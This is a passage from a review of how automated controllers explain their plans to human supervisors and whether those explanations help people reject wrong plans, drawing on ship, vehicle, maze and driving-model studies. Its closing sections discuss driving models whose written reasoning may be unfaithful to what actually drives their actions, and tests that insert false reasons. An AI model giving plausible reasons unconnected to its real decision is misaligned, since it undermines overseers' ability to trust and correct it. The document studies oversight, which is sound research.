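The explanations are one-sided because the third step discards every term on which the alternative was better. The chosen plan has the lowest total, so it must be better on at least one term than any alternative with a higher total, and the program can always find a reason in its favour, however narrow the margin. Jose and colleagues limited each comparison to one term to avoid overloading the officer. A second sentence giving the alternative's biggest advantage would take longer to read, but it would give the officer a reason to object.

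The explanation is equally tidy when the cost function contains a mistake. In the head-on meeting described earlier, the starboard turn cost 17 and the port turn cost 56, of which 40 was the penalty for breaking the rules. Suppose a programming error shrinks that penalty to a hundredth of its proper size. The port turn now costs 16.4, so the planner proposes it. The port turn is slightly better than the starboard turn on collision risk, so the officer reads that it passes the other ship at a greater distance. This is true, but the program leaves out the rules term, which contains the mistake, because the port turn does worse on it.

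A term missing from the cost function has the same effect. If the 40° turn in the crossing example took the ship over a shoal that the cost function did not include, the officer would still read only about the 0.9 miles.

### What four officers made of the explanations

The four officers who tried the system held or had held certificates for management-level posts on deck. They supervised a simulated fast, highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat on a ferry route in calm conditions. The display showed the proposed track in white and the alternative in orange, with the explanations beside the map. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

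| Encounter | Decisions |
|---|---|
| One vessel, head-on | All four accepted |
| One vessel, crossing | All four accepted |
| Two vessels, both head-on | One accepted, three declined |
| Two vessels crossing, one with right of way and one without | Three accepted, one declined |

The officers rated the explanations favourably overall, and also for their usefulness in supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They also liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide whether to accept the system's choice. Jose and colleagues suggest that the display may have lacked things navigators normally rely on, such as radar plotting tools, a full electronic chart or a live camera. The officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested extra workload, probably because they had more to read.

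How much the explanations helped seemed to depend on the traffic. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the plotted trajectory was clear enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest showing them when the supervisor asks.

Three of the four also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. For each encounter, the researchers had chosen a characteristic that they thought a seafarer would ask about, but they did not always guess well. One officer said that alternatives with a lower speed were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Officers also asked for alternatives that differed in how closely, and how soon, the ship would pass the other vessel. One suggested that the system could offer a first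 alternative and let the supervisor replace it.

The encounter with two head-on vessels is the most informative. Three officers declined the plan because of the possibility of talking to the other ships, which no comparison of cost terms could have raised. An officer who accepted the plan said that the alternative had made it easier to accept. This approval is the only decision that Jose and colleagues link to the comparison. All four encounters came with explanations, so there is no way to know what the officers would have decided without them.

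### Explaining a move by its limits

The reason for a move may be a cost term on a ship, but in an industrial plant it is often a limit that the controller has reached. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) explain individual moves by model predictive controllers using a graph of expert knowledge about the physics of the process, an algorithm that looks for causes in measurements over time, and Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multipliers, which are numbers produced by the optimization.

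Each limit has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the controller's result would improve if someone relaxed that limit slightly. The multiplier is zero if the limit isn't holding the controller back. In the reactor example from the previous section, someone fixed a cooling valve in place and forgot to release it, so the controller cut the feed by 1 unit. Opening the valve by one step would allow half a unit more feed, so if the controller is trying to maximize the feed, the multiplier on the valve's limit is 0.5. The temperature limit has the same multiplier, so the operator would have to examine only these two limits, rather than the whole plant, to find the forgotten valve.

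Naagarajan and colleagues tested their method on greenhouse climate control, heating and ventilation in buildings, and a chemical process, and experts validated the results. The method scored 0.478 for explanation accuracy, 53% higher than LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each input matters by varying the inputs slightly. Removing any one of the three kinds of evidence lowered accuracy by 32 to 37%. The score is still well short of 1, even though the method draws on the optimizer's own numbers.

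### Planning again with the supervisor's change

Comparing cost terms works only for alternatives that the planner has already scored. Krarup and colleagues instead make the planner produce a new plan that includes the supervisor's suggestion. In their running example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets in a warehouse with six shelves. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up.

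The program turns this question into a constraint. It adds a marker to the planning task that switches on when Tom loads the second pallet, and makes that marker part of the goal. The same planner solves the altered task, and the program checks the resulting plan against the original task. The user sees both plans side by side, with colours marking actions that are new, missing or rescheduled. The new plan takes 23.502 units because Jerry has to wait for Tom to clear a shelf. The user can accept this answer or add another constraint.

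The new plan can also be better than the original. Planners often cannot find the best plan in the time available, and a constraint sometimes leads the search to a better one. When Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, the new plan took about a third less time than the original in the most extreme case. A supervisor who asks the right question can therefore discover that the controller's plan was poor, which the ship's explanations could not reveal.

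The median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem, but the planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. It failed most often on questions that removed an action from the plan (30 of 120), the kind people had asked most often. A ship's officer may not have three minutes to wait, and if the planner finds no plan, the officer can't tell whether the alternative is impossible or the planner was too slow.

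A new plan can also include the suggested action without really testing it. When the question was why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner returned a plan in which Tom prepared the shelf but nobody used it. That plan took 23.004 units. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to the goal, the plan took 29.003 units.

A constraint can only rule out plans that the planner's model allows, so it cannot add anything the model lacks. The officers who wanted to radio the other ships could not have asked for that with a constraint, because the planner had no such action.

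To evaluate the whole system, Krarup and colleagues had 20 people use it to understand the warehouse plan. One group saw the differences between plans highlighted, while the other saw the plans side by side without highlighting. Participants rated how satisfied they were with the explanations. The original warehouse plan was the best possible, so the study did not test whether participants could catch a wrong plan.

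*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the approach to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a robot that moves from place to place while its battery drains. Users can ask, for example, why an action doesn't happen earlier, why the plan isn't shorter or why it uses an action so many times. A web-based tool then searches repeatedly for the best plan that fits the question.

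Sarwar also tries to prove that no plan exists when the planner finds none. No general procedure can always decide whether a plan exists for a hybrid system, so he uses a bounded analysis of the states the system can reach. If the proof succeeds, the supervisor knows that the suggestion is unworkable under the controller's model.

### Correcting the supervisor's picture of the task

A plan can look wrong because the supervisor is mistaken about the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe a Fetch robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. To move a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot may topple sees no reason for it to tuck.

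Chakraborti and colleagues represent the robot's and the person's models of the task as lists of facts, such as what each action requires and what it changes. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's list that makes the robot's plan the best available. In the example, the person needs only one correction, that moving requires the arm to be tucked, and doesn't need to hear about the torso.

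A minimal correction may no longer be enough once the person learns more. Suppose they later learn that the robot must also lower its torso to move, but not that tucking the arm does this automatically. The plan now seems to be missing a step. To avoid this, the program can look for the smallest explanation that will remain valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here, that explanation contains two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

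In some of the tests, these explanations contained only about a fifth of the differences between the two models. Finding them can be slow. For one problem, the search for a minimal correction took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. There may also be several equally small corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that people value such corrections differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

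The method assumes that the program already has an accurate model of the person's beliefs and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn that model.

For a supervisor, the bigger problem is that the corrections all move the person towards the controller's model. In the head-on meeting, the planner assumed that the other ship would carry straight on, and an officer who expected it to turn would disagree with the plan. The program would explain the plan by telling the officer, wrongly, that the other ship will hold its course. Even so, this explanation may be more useful than a comparison of costs, because it shows the assumption the plan depends on. The officer can check that assumption by radio or by watching the other ship, as long as they treat it as a claim rather than a correction.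 Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person argue for changing the robot's model instead.

Sarwar uses model reconciliation to explain why no plan exists. In one example, a person expects a warehouse robot to take a certain route, but the robot's model contains an obstacle in one of the cells on that route, and the program reports it. Someone who has just moved the obstacle would know immediately that the robot's map is out of date.

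### Controllers without a written cost function

Some controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Designers write a reward that scores what happens during training, and the controller learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The controller produces only one number for each action, so supervisors cannot break the prediction down as Jose and colleagues break down a planner's cost.

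Reward decomposition solves this by having the controller learn a separate prediction for each part of the reward. The total for an action is the sum of its parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a),

where s is the situation and a is the action. In an invented example, a delivery drone can fly over a busy road or around it. Its predictions for crossing the road are +9 for progress, −2 for battery use and −3 for danger, a total of 4. For the detour they are +6, −3 and −0.5, a total of 2.5. A display with all three parts would show the supervisor that the drone is accepting more danger in return for faster progress.

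This is more balanced than the ship's explanations because it includes the part of the reward on which the alternative is better. However, the numbers are the controller's learned predictions, which may be wrong. If the controller rarely encountered traffic during training, it may predict only −0.5 for danger when crossing the road, and the display will show a reassuringly small number. The method also requires a reward with parts that people can understand.

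Another approach shows people how the controller behaves before they have to supervise it. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm looks for situations where the choice of action matters a lot, measured by the gap in predicted reward between the best and worst actions, and compiles short sequences around them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later version that selects more varied sequences, as well as research that combines such summaries with other explanations.

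*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested the two approaches together. Reward decomposition substantially improved participants' understanding of the controller, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in certain situations. The researchers thought their task may have suited reward decomposition particularly well. An earlier experiment combined HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the controller, but the maps added little.

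Summaries may be more useful when several controllers work together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people were better at answering questions about how the controllers coordinated when they used a new kind of summary than when they used one that showed each controller's most likely sequence of tasks side by side.

A good summary may show a supervisor which situations to watch closely. But HIGHLIGHTS uses the controller's own predictions to decide which situations are important, so it can leave out the mistakes that a supervisor most needs to see. If a controller wrongly predicts that crossing a road and flying around it are about equally good, the gap between the two predictions is small, and the summary will probably leave that situation out.

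### Language models

All of these methods must turn a supervisor's question into a calculation and the result back into words. Jose and colleagues used fixed sentences, and Krarup and colleagues had users build their questions from a list of standard forms. A language model could let supervisors ask in their own words, and Jose and colleagues suggest that officers could use conversational AI to explore possible manoeuvres in more depth. If the model only translates, a program can compare the figures in its sentences with the planner's output. It would be harder to catch the model giving a plausible reason that played no part in the planner's calculation, such as allowing for the wind.

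Some researchers have let the language model control the system itself. In *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (2025), the model chose actions for robots on a production line and explained each choice by comparing it with other options. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning performed better, but the researchers still saw a case for the language model because it could justify its decisions in words and users could discuss them with it. They argued that this would help users verify its behaviour and give them confidence in it.

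However, there is less basis for that confidence than with the ship planner. The ship's explanations come from the same costs that determined the manoeuvre, so an engineer can trace each sentence back to the calculation. A language model that controls the robots generates both the action and the reason for it, and there is no separate cost function to check the reason against. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes whether people can trust or interpret such decisions in safety-critical settings as an open question, and examines how the models arrive at their control decisions and when they fail.

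## Do explanations help people turn down a wrong plan?

An officer who reads that a turn will take the ship past another at 0.9 miles rather than 0.1 can accept the turn without checking, work out the encounter from scratch, or use the explanation to check the turn. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain from a right answer, often without being aware of it. On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more worthwhile than either blind acceptance or redoing the task.

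### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. Participants had to find which of four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Invented numbers show why the path might help in some mazes and not in others. Suppose the suggestion is wrong one time in five, and a person dislikes a wrong answer as much as 200 seconds of work. Accepting without checking then costs 0.2 × 200 = 40 seconds on average. The costs of the three options, in seconds, might be:

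| | Accept unchecked | Solve the maze alone | Follow the path, and solve the maze if the path is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 40 | 10 | 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 |
| Large maze | 40 | 90 | 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 |

Without the path, this person solves the small maze and accepts the suggestion in the large one. With the path, they check both, but this prevents mistakes only in the large maze, because they were already catching them in the small one. If the path were a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") that took 60 seconds to follow, checking the large maze would take 78 seconds, and the person would go back to accepting the suggestion.

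In the first study, 340 people recruited online worked on mazes measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests, so participants had no reason to defer to them as the work of a better solver. Without a path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Showing the path made no notable difference in the small or medium mazes, but in the largest mazes people accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the medium mazes too. Since it didn't, a task may have to be very laborious before an explanation changes what people do.

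In their later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. People also valued explanations more when they were easy to follow or came with harder mazes.

By the same arithmetic, supervisors have less reason to check a controller that is rarely wrong. If the suggestion were wrong only once in a thousand mazes, people who accepted it unchecked would lose 0.2 seconds on average, while following the path through a large maze would still take 10. Checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were as bad as about 10,000 seconds of work, or nearly three hours. A collision is far worse than that, so an officer has good reason to check. But an officer who has approved hundreds of sound turns may not feel the risk strongly enough to do it.

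### What an explanation lets a person verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer. It treats a path as an unusual case because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 tasks, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the pair did not do better. Many of these explanations marked the facts about a defendant or a loan applicant that had most influenced a prediction. In five tasks, including the mazes and questions with supporting text from Wikipedia, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the pair did better. In the other three, the pair did better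 even when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

The close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance, because Fok decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. The argument also covers only single decisions. Explanations that don't help an officer judge one turn may still help an engineer find a fault in the planner.

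An explanation of the system's reasoning is limited in what it can teach a person, because good reasons don't always come with a right answer, or flawed reasons with a wrong one. The reasons may be plausible although the answer is wrong. For example, the explanation for a ship's planned turn may be accurate even though the turn is based on a bad forecast. The reasons may also be flawed although the answer is right. Someone who notices the flaw may then reject a good answer, and even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem again and saves no time.

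Even a path drawn through the maze doesn't always show whether the recommended exit is right. If the path crosses a wall, it is invalid, but another path to the same exit may exist. Fok also imagines a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to measure the paths to the other two. Fok expects that showing the shortest path to all three would help, though nobody had tested this. The plotted turn on the ship's chart is like the single path, because the officer cannot tell from it whether a better turn exists.

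### How an error shows on the display

Most displays of a controller's reasoning are harder to check than a maze path but easier to check than a list of influential facts. The experiments with uninhabited vehicles at the University of Western Australia used displays of this kind. In each mission, a student chose between two vehicles by their scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, where lower was better. The three scores had different weights in each mission, and conditions along a vehicle's route, such as rain, could change the scores.

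Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 has a score of 20 and vehicle 2 a score of 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8. Its true score is therefore 28, which makes vehicle 2 the better choice. The decision aid leaves out the rain and recommends vehicle 1.

The basic display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* shows the student the scores, the weights and a rain symbol on the map. The student has to notice the symbol and do the sum. The fuller display adds a bar graph of the scores the aid calculated, with symbols above each bar for the conditions it took into account. Vehicle 1's bar stands at 20 with no rain symbol above it, so a student who compares the graph with the map can see that the aid missed the rain. Sometimes the aid instead counts the rain but adds the wrong amount, and the symbol appears with the wrong number beside it.

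However, the fuller display also labels vehicle 1 "better" on travel time and may put a green border around its bar. Both marks come from the same faulty calculation, so a student who looks only at the labels finds three wrong signs that agree with one another.

Finding a mistake was also not enough to show that the advice was wrong. In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the aid had made a mistake too small to change the answer. The researchers included these missions so that students would not reject the advice as soon as they saw any error. Students therefore had to work out whether each mistake mattered, which made checking take more effort.

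As the first section described, the fuller display helped the 131 students accept more good advice but not catch detectably more of the bad. Its effect on the hit rate was very large. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation an experimental change accounts for, was 0.34, and researchers usually call 0.14 large. It was 0.16 for sensitivity and 0.18 for bias towards agreeing. As with the invented display B, these two changes roughly cancelled out for the bad advice.

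In the large mazes, by contrast, the explanation helped people reject wrong answers. One likely reason is that a path through a wall is visibly impossible, whereas people notice a missing rain symbol only if they look for it.

### Information without a recommendation

People may look less carefully once they have a recommendation. If so, a display might help more if it gave the information and left the choice to the person. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) varied the recommendation and the information separately. Its 142 students each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw the final scores the system had calculated, and a third also saw how it had calculated them. The recommendations were right in 82.5% of missions. After each mission, the second and third groups had three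 seconds to judge whether the system's information had been accurate.

| | With a recommendation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Recommendations made students faster and more accurate, but slightly worse at spotting false information. That decline was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but amounted to only about one display in a hundred. It fits the idea that recommendations make people look less carefully, but does not suggest that designers should remove them.

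Extra information improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation. Students who had both chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, compared with 86% in training, when they had neither. Following every recommendation would have given the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. By Fok's standard, the students and the aid together did better than either alone, although some of the gain over training may have come from practice. Students who had the information but no recommendation were right 86% of the time, no better than when students had neither.

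Students in the experiment were also faster when they saw more information. Those who saw only the final scores took an average of 19.9 seconds to make a correct choice, while those who also saw the calculation took 15.7 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple graphics. Another reason may be that students who saw only a score had to recalculate it to check it, while the others could match the symbols above a bar with those on the map. Yet the two groups were about equally good at spotting false information.

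### Explaining the rules in advance

Supervisors can also learn beforehand how a controller works and where it goes wrong. Fok gives the example of photographers who know that a camera's automatic exposure errs in snow and override it there, without needing an explanation of each exposure.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship that was in danger of colliding with another. An aid called Caskade gave a left turn and a right turn penalties between 0 and 1 for passing too close, for straying from the original course and for departing from the collision regulations, then recommended the turn with the lower total. The regulations usually favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. Each student had 40 encounters, of which 32 required a turn, and Caskade recommended the wrong turn in four of those.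 Students had eight seconds to respond.

In an earlier study, the aid had ignored the regulations, and students often refused left turns that broke the rules they had just learned. This time, Caskade took the regulations into account, and the students knew it. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study. For left turns, the figure rose from 48% to 61%. They followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, down from 85%.

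Taken at face value, this is the best result for oversight outside the mazes, because students accepted more good advice and less bad advice. But the two experiments used different students, and the algorithm changed along with the instructions, so students may have responded to better advice rather than to knowing the rules behind it. Pharmer and colleagues also report the earlier study's figures inconsistently. Elsewhere in their paper, they give its rate as 63% for left turns and 71% overall, which would leave almost no improvement in accepting good advice.

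In the new experiment, students hardly distinguished good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant and corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.1. It is also unclear whether the ships were any safer, because Pharmer and colleagues first conclude that the ships passed each other at greater distances than in the earlier study, and later that the distances were equivalent.

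### Stated confidence

A controller could also display a confidence level for each plan, so that supervisors check most carefully when the plan is most likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment with uninhabited vehicles, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and each label appeared in about half of the missions.

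Seeing the aid's confidence did not improve students' accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but it did affect their decisions. When the aid was highly confident, they decided faster and accepted more of its advice, both good and bad. When it was only somewhat confident, they decided more slowly and accepted less of both. The confidence label changed how willing they were to agree, but they told good advice from bad about equally well in both cases. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would send students to the fuller display, but the two kinds of information did not strengthen each other.

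The label was of so little use by itself because the aid's advice was worth following even when its confidence was not high. In those cases, which made up half the total, the advice was still right 60% of the time. A student who always followed the aid would have been right 75% of the time. One who chose the other vehicle whenever the aid was not highly confident would have been right in 90% of the high-confidence cases and 40% of the rest, or 65% overall. In an earlier study, by contrast, pilots who saw an aid's confidence in its advice about icing relied less on bad advice. That aid was right only a quarter of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting its low-confidence advice.

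Confidence information should be more useful when people cannot check everything. Of every 100 pieces of advice in the vehicle experiment, about 25 were wrong, and about 20 of those came with low confidence. A supervisor with time to check only half of the advice could examine most of the errors by starting with the low-confidence advice. The students did one task at a time, with up to 25 seconds for each, and the researchers suggest testing confidence information on people who have other work to do at the same time.

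Pharmer and colleagues gave confidence percentages to half of the 56 students in their second ship experiment. This time, eight of Caskade's 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. It was wrong more often in difficult encounters, where left and right turns would give similar passing distances.

| Encounter | Recommended turns | Wrong | Stated confidence | Followed by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
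| Easy | 9 | 0% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 27% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 41% | 65–69% | 64% |

Students who saw the percentages followed 76% of the correct turns, compared with 75% among those who did not. They followed 61% of the wrong turns, compared with 51%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Students depended on the aid less in difficult encounters, presumably because they learned from the score after each encounter that it often failed there. Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to depend on it more.

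Caskade's stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right. It was always right in easy encounters and right about 59% of the time in difficult ones, but its stated confidence varied only between 65% and 80%. A student who took the numbers literally would have been too cautious in easy encounters and too trusting in difficult ones.

Rejecting wrong recommendations did not make the students' ships safer either. The ships passed more than 55 pixels apart on average when students followed a wrong recommendation, and about 21 pixels apart when they rejected it. Students who rejected the advice may then have steered badly. The turn with the best combined score may also not always have kept the ships furthest apart, since Caskade also counted efficiency and the regulations. Either way, the share of wrong plans that people reject can overstate how much danger they avoid.

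### Letting people choose how much they see

In the 2024 experiment, students could not choose which display they saw. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people who ask for information are more likely to read it. They let students choose between the basic and fuller displays in 50 missions, and compared these with 50 using only the basic display and 50 using only the fuller one. The aid was right 80% of the time.

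In the first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display in 39% of missions, and 12 of them never chose it. In the second, 88 students chose it in 43% of missions, and 21 never did. Opening it took no extra time and barely cluttered the screen, so students probably often skipped it because reading it took effort. Students in the first experiment tended to open it for missions they had rated as harder. Their average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they opened it and 3.9 for the rest.

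Letting students choose between the basic and the fuller display did not make them more accurate than giving them either one all the time. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 88% with the basic display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when students could choose. The correct rejection rate was highest with the basic display, but the differences were not significant. Students were more biased towards agreeing with the fuller display (c = −0.48) than with the basic one (c = −0.30). They also reported a higher workload in the missions where they had to choose.

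Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students may have been poor judges of how hard a mission was or how well they were doing. Supervisors also need the reasoning most when the plan is wrong, which is when a mission can look easy. If an aid overlooks the one condition that matters, nothing in its recommendation prompts the student to open the display.

Across the group's six experiments with the vehicle task, the fuller display improved the hit rate, sensitivity and speed, and lowered reported workload, but it did not improve the correct rejection rate.

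### Raising the stakes

If people weigh the drawbacks of checking against its benefits, they should check more when a mistake is more serious. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) attached a larger financial penalty to some decisions in a similar vehicle task. Students could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When the penalty was larger, they used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

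A more transparent display instead led students to use the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display may have let them verify the advice without the calculator, which would have saved them money without making them less accurate. Or they may have felt well enough informed to stop checking. The difference would matter a great deal on a ship, where the officer might read the explanation instead of looking at the radar.

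Tatasciore and colleagues varied the stakes in the same way in their first experiment and found no such effect. Students opened the fuller display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, not a significant difference, and were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the risk was high. The maze study with higher payments supports Loft and colleagues' result. Higher stakes seem to help at least sometimes, perhaps mainly when people have a definite way to check, such as a calculator or a path to follow.

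### When more agreement is an improvement

Many of these displays made people agree with the aid more often. Whether that is good depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose a display raises acceptance of both good and bad plans by 10 percentage points. If the aid is right 75% of the time, people accept 7.5 more good plans and 2.5 more bad ones out of every 100, a net gain of five correct decisions. If it is right 40% of the time, they accept four more good plans and six more bad ones, a net loss of two. In general, if a share p of the plans is right and acceptance rises by δ, the net gain per plan is δ × (2p − 1), which is positive only if the aid is right more than half the time.

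This treats both mistakes as equally serious, as the vehicle experiments mostly did. If accepting a bad plan is k times as harmful as refusing a good one, agreeing more is worthwhile only when k is less than p/(1 − p). That limit is 3 for an aid that is right 75% of the time and 7 for one that is right 87.5% of the time, like Caskade in the first ship experiment. A needless takeover uses some fuel and some of the officer's time and attention, while a bad turn can lead to a collision. With an aid that errs as often as those in the experiments, a display that only makes officers agree more often could easily do more harm than good.

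For a controller that is wrong once in a thousand plans, the limit is 999, and agreeing more often looks much more reasonable. Fok similarly would judge reliance on advice by who was more likely to be right at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI system 99.999% of the time, accepting the system's answer is sensible whenever the person is unsure, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

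By that standard, an officer who approves every turn from an excellent controller is relying on it appropriately. But that officer stops no wrong turns, so the approval adds nothing to safety. A display can therefore encourage appropriate reliance and still fail as a tool for oversight. To succeed, it has to help the officer recognise the few turns where the officer's judgement is better than the controller's.

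### Students, frequent errors and instant feedback

Nearly all the participants in the vehicle and ship experiments were students who had learned the task less than an hour before. Their sessions lasted from about 45 minutes to two and a half hours. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students were still improving at the end, and that the fuller display raised sensitivity in the last block of their second experiment but not in the first. People may need practice before they can use such a display well. A two-hour session is also too short to produce the boredom and habit that come with months of watching a reliable system.

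The aids were wrong in 12.5% to 25% of the decisions that mattered, which probably kept students more alert than officers who rarely see an error. But each student saw only four or eight errors in the ship experiments, and ten in each condition of the study with a choice of displays. Ten bad plans give a much less precise estimate of the correct rejection rate than forty good ones give of the hit rate, so any one experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

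Students in the vehicle studies of 2024 and 2025 also learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, and those in the ship experiments saw a score. Such feedback quickly teaches people how far to trust an aid. Officers seldom get it, because a poor turn usually ends without an accident and they never find out what the alternative would have led to. Gegoff and colleagues list the feedback as a limitation of their study. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training, and their explanations still reduced overreliance in the largest mazes.

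The display could also reveal the errors in these studies. In the vehicle task, the map was always correct and the aid's graph was sometimes wrong, so a careful student could find every mistake by comparing the two. The maze likewise always showed its walls. A wrong forecast of another vessel's course, like the one in the head-on meeting, creates no such mismatch for an officer to find.

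## Does the explanation match what the controller does?

In the vehicle and ship experiments, the aid's explanation came from the same calculation as its advice. Other explanations are less closely tied to the decision. Suppose a self-driving car slows down, and the passenger reads on a display that it is slowing for a red light. The light is red, so the explanation looks right. But the car may be slowing only because its controller tends to continue whatever it was doing a second earlier. If so, it might drive through the next red light it approaches at a steady speed.

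A faithful explanation states the factors that determined the controller's choice. The sentence about the red light describes the road correctly and matches the car's movement, but it is unfaithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model may drive better when it writes out its reasoning, even if that reasoning is unfaithful.

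### Where a false reason can come from

The program that explained the ship's turns based its sentences on a comparison of the planner's own costs, though the sentences left things out. They can still be false if the planner later departs from the forecast decision, or if the quantity shown to the officer poorly represents the cost. For example, if the collision cost depended on speed as well as distance, the planner might choose a turn because the ships would pass more slowly, while the officer read only about the distance.

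A second model that writes the explanation afterwards is given the situation and the plan, but not how the controller chose the plan. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, used this method to prepare training data for driving models. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model, a description of the traffic around a human driver and the path the driver then took, and had it explain the path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the roughly 50,000 explanations and sent back two, which is good evidence that the explanations were plausible. But the drivers had not recorded their reasons, so the reviewers could not tell whether the explanations were true. A model given the same task would probably write a plausible reason for a bad turn too.

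Many newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and instructions, write out their reasoning, and then output a path. The written reasoning may not have caused the path, even though it comes first, because the model still has the images, the car's speed and its recent movement and can rely on those instead. The text may also be wrong about the road.

### How to test for a match

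Researchers test whether a reason matters by changing one thing and watching what else changes:

- They can change the stated reason and see whether the plan changes. If the text goes from "the road is clear" to "a car is blocking the lane" and the path stays the same, the text probably had little to do with the path.
- They can change the plan and see whether the explanation follows. For instance, a false record of the car's recent movement might make the model turn right instead of left. A faithful explanation would then mention that movement, or at least stop arguing for a left turn.
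- They can hide something the explanation cites. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its own lane. If the tree disappears from the images, the car should carry straight on.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If the images clearly show a blocked lane, the model may brake regardless of the text, even if the text affects its actions in less obvious situations.

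### One test on an empty road

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, changed the stated reason. One of their models was Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. They ran it in a simulator on a straight city street with no other traffic and the traffic light fixed on green. The test went like this:

1. Let the model write its reason and output a path as usual.
2. Feed the model's own reason back in through the mechanism that will later insert false ones. The path should not change. If it does, the mechanism itself is disturbing the model. In 24 such checks, it never changed.
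3. Insert a false reason, for instance that a car is in the way and the model should brake. Keep the images and the random numbers the same.
4. Compare how far ahead the old and new paths reach after two seconds.

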